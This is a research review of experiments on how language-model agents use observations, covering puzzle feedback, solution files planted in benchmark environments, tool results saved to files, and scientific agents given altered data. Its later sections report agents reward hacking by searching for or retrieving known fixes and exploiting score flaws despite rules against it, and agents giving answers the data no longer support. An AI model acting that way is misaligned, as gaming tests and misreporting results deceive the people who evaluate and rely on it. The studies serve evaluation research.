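Göbel and colleagues attribute the result to poor feedback. The agent could see that a move was legal and where the blocks now were, but not whether it was any closer to the goal. A failing software test, by contrast, points to a particular fault. In six puzzles, the step-by-step agent decided that there was no solution and gave up, but the other version solved four of them. The explanation is plausible but untested. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, as they propose, would test it directly.

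There is a simpler reason to expect a small effect in Blocksworld. Observations save the model some work in keeping track of the blocks, but it could deduce them all in advance, because the prompt contains the rules and the starting position, and every legal move has exactly one outcome.

The comparison also favored the version without step-by-step feedback, because the checker allowed it to guess repeatedly. It made a median of 15 attempts on puzzles it failed to solve. The step-by-step agent had the same three minutes but had to call the model for every move.

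Memory may have helped both versions. On the 49 puzzles that both versions and two conventional planning programs all solved, the model's plans were about the same length with or without feedback. They were often shorter than those of a program designed to shorten its plans. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling solutions to a very well-known puzzle, which would mean it had a usable script before its first move. They point to earlier work in which success fell almost to zero after researchers renamed the actions.

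### Accurate observations that made an agent worse

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, kept the feedback but varied its form. They tested an agent running on OpenAI's o1 on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. At each step, the agent chose a part, a robot arm tried to move it, and the agent received a new observation. The agent had 20 steps to free the last part. Depending on the trial, the observation was a colour photograph, a photograph with depth information or an exact written description of the state of every part.

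The agent misread the outcome of about 22% of its moves when it was given photographs and 5% when it was given exact descriptions. It still solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials in every condition. It reached that 80% success rate in 11 steps with photographs and 15 with exact descriptions, but ten trials are too few to conclude much from a four-step difference.

The researchers wondered whether the misreadings were helping. To test this, they gave GPT-4o false feedback in a simulated lockbox with written descriptions, reversing the reported outcome of a move with a set probability. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials, or 7 in 30. When 40% of the reports were wrong, it solved about 2.85 times as many, or roughly 20 in 30. Higher error rates lowered its success again.

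False reports probably help by interrupting repetition. With accurate reports, the agent repeated a sequence of at least three moves in about 80% of trials, and the rate of such loops was about 26% lower at the best noise level. When a part does not move, the puzzle stays the same, so the agent sees the same state again and tends to make the same choice. A false report changes the agent's history, which can lead it to choose a different move.

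False reports would not have changed the choices of an agent following a fixed script, so GPT-4o's choices clearly depended on its observations, but it used them badly. "The part did not move" is useful information because it means that some other part must move first. A simple strategy modelled on human behaviour solved the physical puzzle every time by keeping track of such facts. A single report that is wrong 40% of the time is only slightly more informative than a coin toss. GPT-4o therefore did best when its observations were nearly useless, which suggests that fairly random exploration works better than how it used accurate ones. An agent that picks parts at random would be a good comparison.

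Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that the models they tested are out of date and all from one company. They also used different models for the robot and the simulation, so the loops in GPT-4o may not explain why o1 was slower with exact descriptions.

### Results delivered as a file

Many scaffolds now save a long tool result to a file and send the model only a short summary or index, to keep the history from filling up. The agent can still read the full result, but it has to decide to do so. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a geochemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions have a numerical answer that the agent can get only by running the simulation. In one condition, the scaffold pasted the simulator's report into the history. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could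 read any lines it chose.

Accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2 when the agents were given a table of contents instead of the pasted-in report, with no clear change for GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. To find out where the answers went wrong, the researchers reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and searched the logs for the correct value. GPT-5.2 computed it about as often with the report (65% of runs) as with the table of contents (62.5%). But after seeing the correct value, it gave the right answer 95% of the time with the report and 82% with the table of contents.

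The agents had been reading a second file, where the simulator can write selected results in a format that the agent specifies before the run. With the table of contents, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60% of runs and usually answered from the second file. That file gave the same values with more digits, which the agents often cut off instead of rounding. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The agent chose 2.750, which was one of the wrong options.

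To isolate the effect of how the report was delivered, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions. They then continued each run twice, once with the report pasted in and once with the table of contents. The agent could no longer change the simulation. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the report pasted in and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points.

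They then tried two instructions. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. The agents still picked the cut-off number in about seven of ten cases where it was available. Telling them the report was the authoritative source almost ended the skipping. With this instruction, agents that saw the correct value answered correctly about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.2 returned to roughly its original accuracy.

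These agents did use an observation, since the number in their answer came from a tool result. But they took it from the place they had prepared in advance and did not look at the report that the simulator produced alongside it. An agent that is good at fetching the values it expects but slow to consult anything else would behave this way. How much this hurts accuracy depends on the questions, whose wrong options often differ from the right one only in the last digit. With less exacting questions, the same habit would not affect the score. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs with little net loss, and when Zhang and colleagues told it to use the report, its accuracy rose by about eight points.

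### What long tasks can show

The strongest general argument against the fixed-script view comes from the length of the tasks that agents now complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled human takes, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*). In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

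A fixed script could reliably finish a long task only in a very predictable environment. If the task took 500 actions, a script would succeed half the time only if the chance of an unexpected result ruining the run were about 0.14% per action, or 1 in 720. In ordinary software work, commands fail and programs contain bugs far more often than that, so agents that finish such tasks must be correcting many of their mistakes.

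The weak point in this argument is the number of actions, because human hours don't convert into agent actions at a fixed rate. A model can write a program in one action that would take a person most of a day. If an agent finished the job in ten actions, a script could succeed half the time even if each action had an almost 7% chance of a surprise. Applying the argument to a particular task requires counting the actions and errors in the trajectories.

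An agent with a long time horizon can also be very selective about which observations it uses. An agent that reacts to every error message and failed test but ignores a useful file it had no reason to expect could still finish a 27-hour task. To find out which observations such an agent needs, an experimenter would have to run the same long tasks with error messages hidden in some runs and file contents hidden in others.

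## Solutions placed in the environment and ignored

In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, tested whether agents use helpful information they had no reason to expect. They put the complete answer to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, then counted how often the agent acted on it. In 97.5% of its runs on one benchmark, an agent saw a command that would give it the answer, but it called that command in only 0.5% of runs.

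The team named this method **solution injection**. It is meant to measure **environmental curiosity**, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

### Planting the answers

For Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the researchers saved the benchmark's own solution as a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. Any agent that lists the folder sees the name, and running the file should complete the task.

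In the third benchmark, AppWorld, agents do everyday digital chores, such as sending messages and managing calendars, by typing commands to simulated apps. The team added a command named `solution`, with help text stating that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The prompt tells agents to read the list of available commands before they start, so they see `solution` in almost every run.

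Each agent normally attempted every task ten times. The standard measure **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task. The team defined two more measures on the same pattern. **Discovery@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts brings the planted solution into the agent's history. **Interaction@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts does something with it, such as opening the file or calling the command. If c of an agent's n attempts at a task count, each measure is the average over all tasks of

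1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include none that count.

Suppose an agent opens the planted file in two of its ten attempts at a task. The formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 for k = 1, 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78 for k = 5, and 1 for k = 10. If the agent doesn't open the file in any of its ten attempts at a second task, the averages over both tasks are 0.1, 0.39 and 0.5. With ten attempts per task, interaction@1 is therefore the share of runs with an interaction, and interaction@10 is the share of tasks with at least one.

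The researchers detected interactions by searching the agent's commands for the name of the planted file or command. This test is rough, since deleting `solution.sh` would count as an interaction, but printing every file in the folder without naming them might not.

### Seen but often left alone

The main comparison covered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the team had fine-tuned on terminal tasks. All three used Terminus, a simple scaffold with a command line as the only tool. The fifth column below shows interactions divided by discoveries.

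| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Interacted with it | Share of sightings followed up | Tasks solved, without → with planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% | 44.6% → 62.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% | 28.0% → 45.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
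| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% | not given → 42.2% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% → 43.1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 63.3% → 62.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% | 34.7% → 34.5% |

Engländer and colleagues write that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. That is true of every model on SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A usually followed up on the solutions they saw. The paper's main range for Terminal-Bench, 37 to 50%, is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the file.

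Whether an agent opened the file also varied from one attempt to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 17.4% of runs, but it did so at least once in 67.4% of tasks. On AppWorld, it interacted with the solution at least once in 5.3% of tasks.

Interacting with the solution didn't guarantee success either. If gpt-oss-120b had opened the Terminal-Bench file equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, and had always followed it correctly, its score would have risen by about 21 points, but it rose by only 11.4. The agent must have opened the file mostly in runs that would have succeeded anyway, or failed to use it properly after opening it.

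### Prompts, reasoning and file names

The Terminal-Bench prompt told the agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting on the task, but gpt-oss-120b ignored `solution.sh` in more than half of the runs in which it saw the file.

The instruction still helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt, 29.3% when asked to explore first, and 37.1% when also told to investigate every file. Adding general advice to be curious to the request for exploration raised the rate by less than one percentage point. The strictest prompt also gave the best single-attempt score on the original Terminal-Bench, 44.5% against 40.0% with the basic prompt, so the extra exploration seems to have been useful even when there was no solution to find.

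Differences in prompts may also explain some of the gap between benchmarks. The SWE-bench prompt tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the error, fix it, run the reproduction again and think about edge cases. An agent that followed these steps would have little reason to open an unfamiliar file. With the basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b's 23.1% on Terminal-Bench is not far above its 17.4% on SWE-bench.

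Increasing the amount of reasoning had a larger effect. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to medium to high increased the share of Terminal-Bench sightings it followed up from 18% to 37% to 46%. On SWE-bench, interactions rose from 0.8% to 17.4% of runs, but on AppWorld they stayed near zero at every setting. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, made almost no difference.

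The file's name had little effect on how often agents interacted with it. On SWE-bench, with a different scaffold and an extra editing tool, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in 8.4% of runs when it was named `SOLUTION.sh` and in 7.0% when it was named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 37.1% for `solution.sh` and 37.5% for `README.md`.

The team also made the answer harder to use. Splitting it across two files left the interaction rate at about 38%, but encrypting it and putting decryption instructions in a second file cut the rate to 19.6%. Hiding the right file among 50 wrong versions, with a checksum to identify it, resulted in a rate of 24.6%. Agents therefore sometimes pursued an answer that took several steps to reach.

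### An extra tool reduces exploration

Many coding agents have a dedicated file editor as well as a command line. Engländer and colleagues tested how the editor affects exploration by running two models on SWE-bench Verified with and without it, in both Terminus and the SWE-agent scaffold. The Command A model in this comparison was trained on examples of bug repair.

| Model and scaffold | Sightings followed up, command line only | Sightings followed up, with editor | Tasks solved with planted solution, command line only → with editor |
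|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18% | 11% | 46.9% → 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18% | 9% | 12.0% → 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 23% | 20% | 42.7% → 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 12% | 6% | 25.2% → 35.2% |

The editor lowered the follow-up rate in every combination. The paper's claim that removing it "roughly doubles" interaction fits SWE-agent but is too strong for Terminus.

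Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor go straight to editing, while agents with only a command line have to inspect their surroundings first. Command A's fine-tuning did not include the editor, so they infer that the habit came from earlier training. Agents that opened the solution tended to do so early in the run, at a median of step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it. If the editor had only delayed this, the second median should have been much later.

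Another possible reason for the drop is that the agent explored more partly because it was struggling and needed help. Without the editor, gpt-oss-120b in SWE-agent solved only 5.8% of the original tasks, compared with 50.8% with it.

The result also conflicts with the paper's claim that the settings with the most curiosity perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. The claim holds for the prompts, but the editor improved performance while reducing exploration.

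### Did the agents avoid the answer on purpose?

To find out whether agents left the file alone because they suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 as a judge to classify the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution and didn't interact with it. For each sighting, the judge read the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

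The judge found no case of suspicion. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 96% of these runs never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in 50% of such runs, mentioned it without planning to look in 44.6%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9%. The paper's discussion describes agents as acting as if they had never seen the solution, but that fits only half of these Terminal-Bench runs.

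In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message friends and roommates who had no Venmo account. It listed the available apps, including `solution`, then decided it needed the phone app and never returned to the `solution` command.

A second check asked whether the agents could use the answer at all. The team gave gpt-oss-120b increasingly direct help on Terminal-Bench:

| Help given | Interacted with the file | Tasks solved |
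|---|---|---|
| None beyond the planted file | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| A message on seeing the file, asking whether any observation might be relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The solution's text in the agent's first thought | no file present | 61.7% |
| The solution's text in the task prompt | no file present | 76.3% |
| An instruction to find the file and run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The agent could usually use the answer when someone pointed it out. A general reminder to reflect alone raised interactions by 16 points. Putting the answer in the user's prompt produced almost 15 points more than putting the same text in the agent's own first thought. Agents may give more weight to what a user tells them than to what they come across or generate themselves.

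These checks don't rule out that the agents have learned that using a planted answer is cheating and act on that norm without writing it down. Such a norm would make sense, since Terminal-Bench's maintainers give a run zero reward if, for example, the agent finds the solution on the internet.

A later experiment shows that agents can use information without mentioning it, so their silence is weak evidence that they ignored it. In *Beyond the Task*, Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated home robot through 24 household requests. In each house they planted a clue to where the requested item was, such as an arrow on the floor pointing to the right room. They compared these runs with runs in the same houses where the clue was useless. With the working clue, GPT-6.1 Sol went first to the correct room 23 percentage points more often, but it stated the link between the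 clue and the item's location in only 7% of runs. The judge in Engländer and colleagues' study would have missed this kind of influence.

Engländer and colleagues offer one argument against deliberate avoidance, which is that more reasoning led to more interaction with the solutions. This is suggestive, but an agent that reasons for longer could also decide that its scruple about using a solution was unnecessary.

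Their `README.md` result is stronger evidence. Programmers routinely open such files, and nothing in the name suggests that the file contains an answer, so an agent with a norm against cheating would have no reason to avoid it before reading it. Yet gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in only 37.5% of runs. Such a norm is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the help text states what the command does and the team tried no neutral name.

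### Fine-tuning on narrow and broad tasks

Since no change to prompts or tools removed the gap, Engländer and colleagues looked for a cause in training. They fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on either a broad set of terminal tasks or AppWorld's training tasks. They consider AppWorld narrower because only four of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks involve the same kind of work. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the team used the shortest successful one as a training example.

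| Tested on | Fine-tuned on | Saw the solution | Interacted with it | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Terminal tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld tasks | 98.4% | 3.7% | 44.2% | 66.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 45.1% | 83.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld tasks | 65.2% | 40.8% | 44.6% | 80.0% |

On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model did much better on a single attempt, but the broadly trained one slightly overtook it over ten attempts. Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training makes a model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts add less. The same crossover appeared without planted solutions. It is small, however, and the two groups' pass@10 scores overlap across three training runs for each kind of model. The difference in interactions on AppWorld is better supported, because all three broadly trained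 models interacted more often than any narrowly trained one.

On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained model interacted with the solution less often, mainly because it saw the solution less often. Both models interacted with the solution about 63% of the times they saw it. Narrow training seems to have made the agent look around less without making it more likely to ignore what it saw.

The team concluded from a third model, fine-tuned on bug repairs, that curiosity doesn't transfer between domains, but the evidence is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, this model interacted with the solutions in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on terminal tasks. On Terminal-Bench, however, it reached 47.5%, close to the terminal model's 50.3%, and it followed up on a slightly larger share of the solutions it saw.

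The experiment also lacks a baseline. A model trained only on general examples of tool use solved about 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and almost none on AppWorld, so its exploration would have been hard to interpret. Because the experiment only compares kinds of fine-tuning, it can't show whether fine-tuning suppressed curiosity the model already had, and Engländer and colleagues leave that question open.

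Keeping only the shortest successful runs may have contributed to the problem. In an ordinary task, opening an unfamiliar file usually just lengthens the run, so this filter would tend to remove examples of agents doing so. Engländer and colleagues point instead to the tool results in the examples, which almost always fit the plan.

They also tried to train the missing behaviour directly, in three ways:

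- They selected training examples in which the agent's first turns showed curiosity.
- They removed files partway through a run and later put them back, to simulate a changing environment.
- They inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from, without training it to imitate those turns.

None of the three attempts raised the interaction rate. The paper gives no figures for them, so it's unclear how much effort the team put into each.

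### How open-loop the agents were

Taken strictly, the label "open-loop sequence generators" doesn't fit even Engländer and colleagues' AppWorld example. After passing over the solution command, gpt-oss-120b read the help text for contact searches, concluded that it needed an access token, and turned to the login command. One piece of help text changed its next action, while another had no visible effect. Successful gpt-oss-120b runs averaged 26 turns on Terminal-Bench, 30 on AppWorld and 63 on SWE-bench. A fixed script would be unlikely to succeed over that many turns in unfamiliar code.

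The planted file is also an unusually weak observation. The agent at first sees only a file name, perhaps among dozens in a listing, and nothing goes wrong if it ignores the name, whereas an error message would interrupt its plan. This objection is weaker when the file names are explicit, and weaker still for AppWorld, where the agent saw a full sentence explaining what the command would return.

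The experiment lacks a useful control, an equally unexpected file with an uninformative name and irrelevant contents. If agents opened that file as often as `solution.sh`, the word "solution" had no effect on them. If they opened it much less often, they were responding to the word, though not reliably. The similar rates for `solution.sh` and `README.md` don't show whether the word matters, since agents have other reasons to open a README.

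A fixed script that listed the folder and then opened every file by name would also score close to 100% on interaction@k in Terminal-Bench, without judging which files were relevant. The prompt that worked best instructed agents to follow much the same routine. A high interaction rate can therefore come from a good habit as well as from noticing something surprising.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) accept that agents often fail to act on what they discover, but they argue for a stricter definition of curiosity. By their definition, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and improves those predictions as it works. It also chooses some actions in order to learn from them, and it keeps what it learned after the original observations have left its history. An agent can open a file marked as the solution without doing any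 of this. Engländer and colleagues measured something closer to noticing relevant information, and their results are consistent with agents choosing what to read according to an existing plan.

### Newer models

The three models in the main comparison are well behind the best models of December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the solution injection experiment on newer ones. Studies of cheating give some idea of what a repeat might find, since many newer agents search for answers they were not given.

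*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad et al., 2026) tested three recent open models on bug repairs in several programming languages. With internet access and ordinary instructions, the agents tried to obtain or reconstruct the known fix in 60.7 to 90.1% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash, a later relative of GLM-4.7, did so in 84.7%. Telling the agents to work out an original solution reduced the range to 9.8 to 14.2%. The agents could follow a norm against using existing answers when the prompt stated it, but showed little sign of following one by default.

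Instructions don't always work so well. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks in which a flaw in the data let them inflate their scores. The agents exploited it in 57.1% of runs, and a rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Unlike in the robot experiment, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that two judges agreed were exploitation. How much an agent writes about a shortcut evidently depends on the setting.

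Stronger models also seem more inclined to do this. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) compared 13 coding agents and found a correlation of 0.72 between their ability and how often they exploited a visible score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain estimated the effect for the coding company Cursor by sealing off project history and most internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and the later Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points. An audit of Opus 4.8's successful runs found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of them.

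Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that most of the newer models tested searched for the fix on hard tasks even after the researcher had removed every trace of it, although Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did so. Gui regards the searching as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. If that's right, the search is partly a script too. Searching for an expected answer is also different from noticing one by chance, so agents that search this way won't necessarily use `solution.sh` when they come across it.

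One of Jain's cases looks more like a response to a surprise. An agent was trying to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the copy on its machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix. The unexpected result changed the agent's strategy, contrary to the open-loop description of agents.

Rahman and colleagues' robot experiment offers the closest evidence on current models, and its results are mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 all used the planted clues and gained 14 to 26 points. Some of this gain may have come from simply following arrows, but other houses had no visible marker, and the agent had to connect several requests to find the pattern. On four of the 24 requests, the clue pointed to the wrong room. GPT-6.1 Sol still walked into that room 59% of the time,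 against 34% expected by chance, and no agent remarked on the failure.

Each house also contained a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip. The hazard was in view during 51 to 81% of requests, depending on the agent, but an agent warned the owner in only one of 60 runs. When the researchers showed the same models a series of images of the hazard developing, with no task to do, every model recognised that it was growing. Asking the agents at the start to report anything unusual made them mention more real patterns, but also more that weren't there. Claude Opus 5.5 reported nonexistent patterns in 79% of the control runs, up from 33%.

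## Scientific agents given altered data

An agent doing scientific work is supposed to base its answer on the data. In October 2026, Zhang and Li altered the data behind questions about human cells to test whether agents do this. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data. When the altered data pointed to a different answer, the agents gave that answer in only 61% of runs.

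### One question in four versions

The multiple-choice questions come from the benchmark BAISBench and are based on the conclusions of 41 published single-cell studies. These studies measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. The agent receives the question, a short background and the study's data files, and can write and run code to analyse the data.

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The correct answer is PECAM1, a textbook marker for endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels.

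Before running the agents, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic that determines which answer the data support. For this question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. They then made three altered versions of the data and did 16 runs on each version, three with each of five models and one with Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.

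| Version | What changed | Answer the data support | Runs that answered PECAM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | PECAM1 | 16 of 16 |
| Shuffled | The order of cells and genes, and the labels of cells and donors | PECAM1 | 16 of 16 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 of 16 |
| Reversed | The values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 | 11 of 16 |

Claude Opus 5.5 still chose PECAM1 after it was deleted from the data, calling it "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can rule them out. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that the withdrawn data did not support an answer, and it did so in all three runs. On the reversed data, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to PAX7 in all three runs and GPT-5.6-Terra did so in two of three.

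### Checking the edits and closing the leaks

A single-cell file holds several copies of the same measurements, including the raw counts. Zhang and Li applied each edit to every copy and recomputed the reference statistic on every file. They accepted a version only if the statistic stayed the same after shuffling, could no longer decide the question after withdrawal, or favoured a particular new option after reversal.

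Other questions needed different edits. When a question asked which cell type was most common, for example, the researchers removed cells of that type until another type outnumbered it. They found 22 questions that could be decided with a single statistic, but dropped four because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer, leaving 18 questions from 13 studies.

An agent could also have detected an edit without analysing any measurements. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Some files also contained precomputed summaries, which would still have shown the original values. The researchers therefore passed every version, including the original, through one program that removed the summaries and standardised the headers, so that all versions had the same format.

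The agents had no web access, and an audit of all 2,944 runs found none that had reached the answer keys or other runs' files. Shuffling changed the answers no more often than a plain rerun did, with 98% agreement in both cases. The changes after withdrawal and reversal are therefore unlikely due to chance.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To combine these results, Zhang and Li define **evidence-grounded accuracy**. It gives credit for a correct answer only if the same agent also reacts when the evidence disappears and follows the evidence when it is reversed. If k is the benchmark's answer and k′ is the answer the reversed data support, it is the probability that all three of these conditions hold:

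- answer(original) = k
- answer(withdrawn) ≠ k, or the agent reports that the withdrawn data do not support an answer
- answer(reversed) = k′

An agent may still use prior knowledge under this definition, as long as its answer also responds to the data. An agent that guessed at random among four options would meet all three conditions only about 5% of the time (¼ × ¾ × ¼).

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit for the old answer after withdrawal | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
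|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models in the first rows average 95% accuracy with data, 83% without it, and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. When the researchers also removed the background text, accuracy without data fell only to 78%, so most of the models' knowledge of the answers came from the questions.

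Haiku 4.5 is the least accurate agent but has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. This doesn't establish that weaker models pay more attention to data. Part of Haiku 4.5's lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that the evidence was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires this report, all six agents score between 17% and 28%. The margins of error are also wide, since there are only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often an agent followed reversed data is 52% to 91% for Haiku 4.5 and 30% to 74% for Sonnet 5.

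The 61% rate for following reversed data is easier to interpret than the 41% from the withdrawal test, because that test forces agents to choose an option when the data support none of them. An agent that makes its best guess hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. It can pass by reporting the problem, but a report that the data "partially" supported the answer didn't count. Opus 5.5 gave that reply in the PECAM1 runs, which is defensible because the remaining data helped rule out the other genes.

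The agents did react to missing evidence in other ways. Their average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, and the median run time rose from 30 to 49 seconds. In 35% of the withdrawal runs, they stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question. They still gave the old answer in 84% of those runs, a pattern Zhang and Li call "noticing without acting".

### Hiding the gene names

Agents might fail to follow reversed data because they can't analyse it well enough. To test this, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and consistently replaced every gene name with a code such as G21386 in the data, question, options and background. The analysis stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they knew about particular genes.

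| Claude agents on the ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the old answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could do the analysis, since they followed the reversed data in 93% of runs once the names were hidden. The rate also rose for the two GPT models, from 53% to 93% and from 53% to 87%. When the names were visible, the agents seem to have often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead of the data.

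Hiding the names helped less after one gene was withdrawn, because agents could still find the answer by elimination. They measured the three remaining genes, saw that none fitted and chose the missing one.

One comparison within the main experiment does not fit this explanation. If prior knowledge was holding agents back, they should have followed the reversed data less often in runs where they had answered correctly without data. They followed it in 62% of those runs and 57% of the others. But this is weaker evidence than the test that hid the names, because the two groups of runs contain different questions, which may differ in other ways, while hiding the names changes one thing about the same question.

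Zhang and Li also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of invented genetics datasets with nothing specific to remember. In one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups. After the researchers swapped the groups, it estimated −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the grader failed both answers, even though the agent had followed the change exactly. Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of runs. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time. On these problems, the agents were limited mainly by imprecise analysis.

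### Scores that favour the old answer

The benchmark gave full marks to an agent that kept PECAM1 after the reversal and zero to one that switched to PAX7. Across all the questions, Zhang and Li calculated how often a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. The benchmark scored 0.11 on this measure, while a good evaluator would score close to 1 and one that ignored the difference would score 0.5.

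This result is almost automatic for the benchmark, because it compares answers with a fixed key and has no information about the change to the data. Judges that read the run could in principle do better. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol a shortened trajectory of each run and the original key, and asked them to grade both the analysis and the answer. The two judges scored 0.12 and 0.10, so reading the analysis did not help. In one case, the Claude judge gave 7 out of 10 to an agent that reported that the samples it needed were missing and answered from general knowledge.

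Three repairs helped, each with a different problem:

- **An option to abstain.** The researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". The Claude agents never chose it with the original data and chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn data. Credit for the old answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The option did little for reversed data, where credit fell from 30% to 21%, because those data do support an answer.
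- **Different instructions for the judge.** The new prompt told judges that matching the key was not enough and that an answer must follow from the agent's own analysis. Their scores on reversed data rose to 0.83 and 0.73. They still gave some credit for old answers after withdrawal.
- **Comparing the agent with itself.** On the invented datasets, a grader can check whether an answer changes in the right way, even if it was inaccurate to begin with. This gives Opus 5.5 credit for moving from 1.87 to −1.87.

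The abstention result also shows that the answer format caused part of the original problem. When Sonnet 5 had to choose a cell type after the relevant gene had disappeared, it named the expected type and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation". When it was given the option to abstain on the same data, it did.

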